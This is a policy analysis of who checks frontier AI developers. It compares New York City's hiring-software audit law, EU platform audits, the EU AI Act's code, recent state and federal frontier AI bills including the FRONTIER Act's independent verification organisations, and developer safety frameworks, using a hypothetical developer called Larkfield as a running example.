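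Stein, Gandhi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), which compares nine auditing regimes. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves where the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the market. For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, and that private auditors handle governance and security under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. Their comparison describes who audits what but does not measure whether the arrangements work, so it is not evidence that governments should copy aviation, where oversight failed in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX.

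AI also differs in who gets hurt. Investors bought Enron's shares, and patients received PIP's implants. A person whose hospital loses its records because someone else misused L4 may have no connection with Larkfield, its customers or its auditor, and so no way to refuse the product or demand a better check. European courts took years to decide what a certifier owed to women who had received the certified implants, and someone with no part in the transaction would probably have a weaker claim. A legislature that wants AI auditors to answer to such people would do better to write that duty into law before the first disaster.

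## Studies of algorithm-audit laws already in force

New York City and the European Union both require companies to pay for outside audits of algorithms. The city's law covers software that employers use to choose staff, and the EU's covers the largest online platforms. Neither law is about frontier AI, but under both, a company hires an auditor whose findings could harm it, and a public body is supposed to act if the audit is bad or missing.

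### New York City's law on hiring software

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

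The audit centres on the impact ratio. If a tool advances 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, though only as a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers need not take any specific action because of an audit's results, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

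The employer decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that ranks applicants by score therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same software and gives equal weight to the score and a manager's opinion does not. Applicants cannot see how much weight the score had.

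The employer also chooses the auditor, and DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. An auditor cannot work for the employer or the software vendor, have a material financial interest in either company, or have helped to develop the tool. An auditor still counts as independent if it hopes to be rehired by the same employer the next year.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the audits in late 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. The rates were only slightly higher among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

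Wright and colleagues could not determine how many of the 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. Such an employer might not use a covered tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool fell outside the definition. It might never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be hiding a completed audit. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The students did not submit applications, so they would also have missed any notices that employers sent by email.

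Some employers probably did hide audits. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The penalty is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while publishing a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant to sue. As a hypothetical example, an employer with such a ratio might face a 1-in-50 chance of the full year's penalty if it doesn't publish, and an extra 1-in-20 chance of a $2 million lawsuit if it does. Its expected cost would then be about $11,000 for not publishing, compared with $100,000 for publishing.

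The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, whereas auditors in the companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. The employers that posted audits may simply have had better tools, but nobody can check this without seeing the audits that employers kept private.

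### What the published audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

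In this larger set, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. One report can contain dozens of ratios, so this figure conflicts less with the earlier count than it seems to.

Missing data caused more trouble. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's ratio is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and their ratio 0.6. If the tool advanced all 50 women, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that in the worst case 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

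Auditors can use test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and DCWP set no requirements for such data because it wanted best practices to develop. Some audits used scores from a random-number function rather than from the hiring tool, so they could not show whether the tool scored men and women differently.

One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or its clients may not have published the audits that their tools failed.

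### An enforcer that waited for complaints

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Its guide asks complainants for the tool's name and type, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know that the employer used a tool.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that found the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

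DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers had posted the results. The difference is large even if some of the 17 would not stand up to investigation. DLA Piper adds that DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

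Researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified all 32 companies as having published audits, so the review did not cover employers that had published none.

It is unclear how much more DCWP could have done. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller thought DCWP could enforce the law proactively and rarely did. DCWP replied that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it would have seen little evidence either way, because it relied mostly on complaints and its hotline lost them. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to look for violations without a complaint or to study why complaints were so rare. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells Local Law 144 audits and would gain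 from stricter enforcement, though their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders research into how automated tools affect employees. If DCWP starts to find many violations under the same audit law, staffing and leadership will have caused more of the failure than critics of the law's design think.

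### Audits of online platforms in the EU

A New York employer that thinks the audit law does not cover it can just stay silent. The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies less discretion. The European Commission designates online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, had to go to court to dispute its designation, and it lost in September 2025.

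Every year, each designated service must hire an independent auditor at its own expense to check its compliance. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor finds deficiencies, the service must take corrective measures, document them in an implementation report and undergo another evaluation, according to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). The service can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures. The duty to act on recommendations applies only when the report is not positive, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes. A lenient auditor therefore spares the service considerable work. Auditors can also decline to give an opinion on a particular point if they explain why.

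The auditor independence rules in the EU's Digital Services Act are stricter than New York's. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. Gujarat allowed its pollution auditors only three years, and a platform can still replace an auditor it dislikes long before the ten years are up. The largest platforms already pay a yearly fee under the Act for the Commission's supervision, so a levy to pay the auditors would have a precedent in the same law.

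Large accounting firms won some of the most prominent work. In the first round of audits, from 2024, EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting and venture capital, and suggests that these firms' habits will shape how algorithm audits develop. The firms have long experience of testing companies' controls and records, but the companies they audit have also long paid their fees.

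Platforms can remove confidential material from the published reports, but they must send the complete report to the Commission and explain what they removed. This is much better than New York's arrangement, under which an employer could keep an unfavorable audit from everyone, including the regulator.

The Commission opened its first case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first round of audit reports appeared. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The fine shows that a regulator with its own investigators can act, but it is not evidence that the audits work. The audits may have helped the Commission choose later targets, but that would be hard to see from outside.

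### Failures that came from the division of tasks

Some of the problems with New York's audit law are easy to fix without changing who does what. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a ban on overwriting old audits. Other problems came from how the law divided the tasks.

Null compliance arose because each employer decided for itself whether the law covered it, and bore the cost of complying if it did. In the EU, the Commission decides which platforms are covered based on their user numbers, so everyone knows which ones must be audited. The comparison is slightly unfair to New York, because the Commission deals with a couple of dozen services and DCWP with thousands of employers. But frontier AI also has few developers, and a regulator could require any developer that claims an exemption to file its reasons. To claim one for L4, Larkfield would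 then have to state that the law didn't cover it, and the regulator could punish Larkfield if the statement was false.

The city's law placed too few duties on the vendors of hiring tools. Wright and colleagues point out that most employers lease their tools, so neither the employer nor its auditor usually has direct access to the training data and inner workings. The city made employers responsible for audits because it had little power over software companies elsewhere. An AI law that made only the hospital or bank using L4 responsible for an audit would create the same problem.

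Neither law gave auditors a complete standard. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of the field by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, had recommended compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, and possibly accreditation for auditors. In the same year, Raji and colleagues warned of auditors "clumsily navigating diffuse performance standards". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that New York supplied a formula but no pass mark, and left auditors to decide how to examine a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors also applied the formula inconsistently. It divides each group's rate by that of the most successful group, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined had at least one ratio above 1.

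The EU's law does require a platform's measures against systemic risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but those words need a great deal of interpretation. KPMG, which TikTok pays for its audit, has to judge what is reasonable for TikTok. When a legislature leaves a standard this open, the auditor and its client do much of the work of setting it.

Relying on complaints can work when people notice the harm, as they do when an employer fails to pay them. A rejected applicant cannot see how a tool scored everyone else, so she cannot tell discrimination from bad luck. The public would find it even harder to notice the danger in a frontier model. Hardly anyone outside Larkfield would know that L4's biological safeguards were weak, and the people who found out by misusing the model would not report it. A regulator would need to know which companies owed an audit, receive every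 audit directly, and check a sample of them without waiting for a complaint.

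## What laws and bills on frontier AI assign to each party

New York's hiring law and the EU's platform rules both require companies to buy an outside audit. Most laws written for frontier AI make developers publish what they do about catastrophic risk and report serious incidents, but few require anyone else to check the developers' claims. As of December 2026, the European Commission has the strongest public powers over frontier models, several American states have passed their own rules, and the most detailed bill in Congress is about to lapse. None of these laws or bills assigns auditors at random or pays them from a common fund, both of which Gujarat did.

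### The EU's public powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Act leaves the details of outside evaluation to a code of practice, published in July 2025, rather than requiring a yearly outside audit as the Digital Services Act does of online platforms. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A developer that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

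A developer that signs must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each model for systemic risk, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. The first is if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks the developer has already assessed. The second is if the developer looked early for evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

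The exception for safe models doesn't cover a model that beats the earlier one on the relevant benchmarks, so Larkfield could use it for a cheaper version of L4 but not for a much stronger L5. The exception for a failed search is more worrying, since only a few hundred people do specialised safety evaluation full time. If Larkfield published a call on 1 March and every good evaluator was busy until the summer, it could release the model in April with no outside evaluation. Larkfield would also judge who was qualified, and it could offer terms that a careful evaluator would refuse.

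Larkfield must still give the AI Office a report on the model that includes any available reports by outside evaluators and explains why it chose those evaluators, or why it had none. Developers that have signed the EU code therefore have to disclose a missing audit, unlike New York's employers, who could keep silent about one.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate the model if those are not enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. For an evaluation, it can ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts. A scientific panel can alert it to dangers. The Commission can then require safeguards, restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Larkfield's revenue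 were $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

Experts appointed by the Commission work for it, so Larkfield cannot choose or replace them. No other text discussed here separates the evaluator from the developer so clearly. But the Commission is not required to evaluate any particular model, and for most releases it will probably rely on the developer's tests and on evaluators the developer picked. It may also act too slowly. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act came two years after it opened the case, and a frontier model would be out of date by then.

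### Disclosure in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Nolan (2025), in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, wrote that it forces major AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and protects whistleblowers. The main duties fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third parties were involved.

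Under SB 53, a developer can lawfully report that it did not use third parties at all. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed that clause before they passed the bill.

SB 53 can punish a developer for breaking its framework, but the developer writes the framework and can change it. Larkfield could raise its danger threshold just before releasing L4 and take up to 30 days to publish its reasons. The public would at least learn that the threshold had changed, which it couldn't count on before SB 53.

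Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which would be 0.005% of Larkfield's revenue. The law's whistleblower protections may prove more valuable than its fines. Boeing's representative and Enron's auditor both saw trouble early but had no safe way to tell anyone outside who could act. SB 53 gives safety staff at AI companies a legally protected way to do so.

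New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53 because the governor weakened it in negotiations after the legislature had passed a tougher bill. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows, and register with a new office in the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier draft required yearly independent audits, and the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has neither provision, so New York will have no more say over a release than California does.

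Illinois passed a frontier model bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill requires annual independent audits from 2028 for developers with revenue above $500 million. Unlike SB 53 and RAISE, it ensures that an outsider checks the developer. It doesn't by itself stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and the New York garages and Gujarat's old audit system both suggest that such shopping matters a great deal.

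### California's voluntary auditors

California's SB 813, a bill about independent verification organisations (IVOs), became Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes on 9 September, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AI Frontiers reports instead that the bill failed in 2026, but its essay describes an earlier version, which would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits and was dropped before the bill became law.

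The original bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped both provisions. A later version would have created a public commission to write standards for AI audits, but the final law does not include it. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written one set of standards for compliance with California law and a more demanding set for advanced safety.

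The remaining provisions set up a scheme for approving auditors. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how a firm can qualify as an IVO and how it can lose that status. The firm proposes its own benchmarks and methods. It may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

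The law doesn't require developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), and it doesn't require anyone to publish an IVO's findings or send them to the state. An IVO's yearly report to the agency and the legislature covers its methods and funding sources, but not its findings about clients. A developer could therefore hire three IVOs, withhold two critical reports and show customers only the third. An audit that followed a recognised standard would be relevant but not decisive evidence in a lawsuit, so a favourable report could still be worth paying for.

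*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as California taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to do so. McNerney, who sponsored it, also says it carries out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel on AI. A modest law can prepare for a stronger one, since a state that wanted compulsory audits in 2030 would first need qualified auditors. But auditors who start out working for clients that hire them voluntarily may develop habits that please those clients.

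Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In an earlier version of the bill, the minimum standards applied to AI audits carried out under any state statute, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's analysis, *AB 1405* (2025). Those standards could be useful if California ever requires frontier developers to be audited, but the registry doesn't create that requirement.

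### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut has kept a version of the legal benefit that California abandoned. Its 2026 AI law, SB 5, creates a multiyear pilot in which the consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to AI Frontiers, an IVO's certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability.

The reward makes companies more likely to use the scheme, so it matters more that the certificates are reliable. Someone injured by a certified model would find it harder to win a case against its developer, even though they had no say in choosing the IVO. AI Frontiers objects that developers, in Connecticut as elsewhere, would typically select and pay their IVOs. The cap of five IVOs only partly stops developers from shopping around for a pass, since even if all five were honest, there would be a good chance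 that one would pass an unsafe developer by mistake.

A pilot in Connecticut could at least produce evidence about IVOs if the department rechecked a sample of certificates and published the results. The state would learn more from that than from the arguments made so far. If the department only approved five bodies and waited for complaints, it would repeat the mistake New York City made.

### Who would fall under the FRONTIER Act

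The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, goes further than any other federal bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, replacing a broader discussion draft from June. As introduced, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers into three tiers.

| Tier | Revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the past 36 months | Main duties |
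|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish a safety framework and follow it, hire a yearly compliance auditor |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, saying that the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". This is sensible for small companies, but a developer moves up a tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds. Suppose Larkfield had raised $30 billion from investors, spent most of it training L4 for its own research and sold only $40 million worth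 of services. It would be in the lowest tier, with no framework, auditor or IVO. The bill lets the Department of Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them.

The bill covers models that developers use only internally. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another agreed schedule, and the IVO's assessment would also cover those risks. The EU's rules are weaker for internal use because they apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market.

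### Two private checkers

Under the bill, a very large developer needs both a compliance auditor and an IVO. The auditor checks once a year whether the developer followed its own safety framework, while the IVO continuously assesses whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. If Larkfield followed a weak framework of its own, it would pass the audit but should not pass the IVO's assessment.

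The developer chooses both its compliance auditor and its IVO. The bill bans any financial interest between the developer and the compliance auditor, and any audit fee that depends on the result. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would also license them. An applicant for a license would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, but the bill doesn't say how an IVO with three clients, all AI developers, could show this. The bill doesn't limit the share of an IVO's income that can come from one client or require developers to rotate IVOs. It also sets no minimum term for an IVO's engagement, so Larkfield could drop a strict IVO and hire another. The Under Secretary could add such limits by regulation.

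The rules on access and reporting are much stronger. Larkfield would have to give its IVO unredacted records and access to systems and staff on request, and the IVO would have to describe any limits on what it saw. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and Larkfield at the same time, so Larkfield could not soften the findings before the government read them. Larkfield would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether the proposed fixes were enough.

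The public would see only a redacted copy, which Larkfield would publish itself. Larkfield could remove trade secrets and anything about its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which might cover much of a safety report. An official who thought Larkfield had removed too much could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. The bill also exempts the reports the government holds from freedom of information requests.

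The drafting is less careful for the compliance audit. One clause gives the government only a redacted copy of the auditor's report, while a general clause on redactions requires developers to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version of whatever they publish. The sponsors should resolve this conflict in favour of the general clause, because an auditor has little protection against its client if its full findings never reach a regulator.

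The bill would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. But it doesn't require regular rechecks of a sample of assessments, and the government could order the developer to obtain the extra assessment, in which case the developer might choose the second checker as well as the first.

### What an IVO would judge, and what it would risk

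An IVO would have to decide whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an odd test to give a safety evaluator. If L4 would bring $20 billion in benefits and had a 1-in-10 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion. On a simple calculation L4 would pass, though hardly anyone would call that risk acceptable. The estimate of the benefits would also come largely from Larkfield. The Under Secretary could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments, but a limit on the risk itself, set by Congress, would be safer.

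As in California, each IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate before granting a licence. The government would approve the detailed standard but not write it. This keeps the tests up to date, which is the main attraction of IVOs, but two developers with similar models could face different tests depending on which IVO they hired.

The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence after finding, for example, that the IVO seriously departed from its plan or passed models with unacceptable risks. An IVO would not lose its licence over a problem it had reported if the developer had ignored its advice. The duty to revoke partly addresses the concern that regulators never use their harshest penalties. It may also make the Under Secretary reluctant to make such a finding, especially if only three IVOs exist.

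An IVO would risk little beyond its licence. The bill sets no fine for an IVO that misleads the government, although other federal laws against false statements might apply. It also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion because an IVO had carelessly passed L4 could recover nothing from the IVO.

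Some protection is defensible, since a firm with assets of a few million dollars could not insure itself against a claim for billions, and without protection there might be no IVOs. But European courts spent years considering what a certifier owed the women who received PIP's implants, whereas this bill would settle that question largely in the certifier's favour before any harm occurred. A cap on damages would have kept IVOs in business and still given them a reason to be careful.

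### Stopping a model

The IVO could recommend changes but not enforce them. The bill requires Larkfield to respond in writing to its IVO's advice, with fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond. It doesn't plainly require Larkfield to follow the advice. If the IVO wrote that Larkfield's plan was inadequate, Larkfield could send that opinion to the government, as the bill requires, and still release L4.

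An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to about 45 days, without advance notice if there was no time for it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violating an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day and, if the violation was willful, up to ten years in prison.

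This is faster than the June draft, which relied on attorneys general asking a court to act, and stronger than anything in state law. It also concentrates power in the Secretary, who appoints the Under Secretary and can overrule her. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary could ignore a warning about a favored developer, or halt a competitor's model for weeks on thin evidence. The bill tries to limit unjustified halts with a quick hearing at which the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). It does less to prevent inaction, though attorneys general in states that asked to receive the IVO's reports would see the same warning.

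Under the emergency power, only the Secretary could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised orders by other federal officials, including the president, but it would also prevent those officials from acting on that ground if the Secretary refused to.

### The texts by task

| Task | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53, New York RAISE | State IVO schemes (California SB 813, Connecticut) | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
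|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Law and code set duties; developer sets its risk thresholds | Developer, in its own framework | California: IVO proposes methods, state sets criteria for IVOs | Government sets minimums; developer writes its framework, IVO proposes tests |
| Produce the evidence | Developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Developer | Developer | Developer, with full access for IVO |
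| Check the evidence | Evaluator chosen by developer; Commission or its experts if they step in | Nobody outside has to (Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly auditor from 2028) | IVO, typically chosen and paid by developer | Auditor and IVO, both chosen by developer |
| Decide on training or release | Developer; Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Developer | Developer | Developer; Secretary of Commerce in an emergency |
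| Impose consequences | Commission, up to 3% of turnover | State, up to $1 million per violation (in New York, up to $3 million after the first) | Courts, which may weigh an audit or certificate | Federal and participating state attorneys general, up to $1 million a day; more for breaking an emergency order |
| Check the checkers | AI Office reads developer's reasons for its choice | Nobody | State approves IVOs; California must have a way to remove them | Under Secretary licenses IVOs; congressional auditors report on the market |

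The FRONTIER Act covers private auditing more completely than the EU's rules do, but the Commission can already send in its own experts, while developers would not have to hire IVOs under the Act until later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and everyone took all the time allowed, no developer would need an IVO before 2029.

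### Federal law against state law

The most heated argument about the FRONTIER Act is over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315. It is unclear whether "new" exempts existing duties. California's SB 813 might survive anyway, because it imposes no obligations on developers. States would keep their general laws, such as those on consumer protection, and their special rules to protect children.

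Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have blocked state laws for three years and that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill covers narrower subjects, but its ban has no end date. People were still arguing about the earlier version on 1 December, when Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill's ban.

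The industry argues that companies can follow one rulebook more easily than fifty. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. This is a fair point about AI regulation in general, but it is weaker for laws that apply only to companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

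Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Trahan has moved towards this position. On 19 November, she released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one. Illinois could then require a tougher audit than federal law does. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was more protective. The answer would matter for a state that paid auditors from a levy but required fewer reports than the federal law.

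The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI regulation without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. Butler's group says that neither the president nor an agency can override state law this way.

H.R. 9925 has made little progress. The House referred it to two committees on the day Obernolte introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when any bill it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in the next one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House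 and 56 in the Senate. That result favours Trahan's revision over the original, but a Republican president could still veto it. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, reports interest in frontier AI safety in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

On the December panel, Butler did not expect a president to sign an AI law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one. Meanwhile, Utah's legislators are considering whether to make audits compulsory and what to do about companies that choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers told the panel that lawmakers should first define what an audit would measure, and New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that he is right.

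## Standards and commitments written by the developers

Most frontier AI laws leave developers to write much of the standard that regulators and auditors then apply. The protection these laws provide therefore depends on what developers put in their safety frameworks and how easily they can remove it.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual process in two stages. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help substantially with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Who makes that decision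 matters because no test can determine how much risk is acceptable.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of the company's models and why the benefits justify those dangers. Colleagues criticise the draft, then the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, normally hear of the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other developers create similar risks anyway.

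The policy contains some real checks on the two executives. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, staff can report violations anonymously, and roughly once a year an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures. The trust can demand an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewer. Under the policy, reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue, a condition the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not set for IVOs.

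Unless the trust asks for one, an external review is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example, if progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind models by 9 in a year, the doubled pace would multiply it by 81. Anthropic has run pilots of external review without waiting for this threshold, but the company decides whether a model has reached it.

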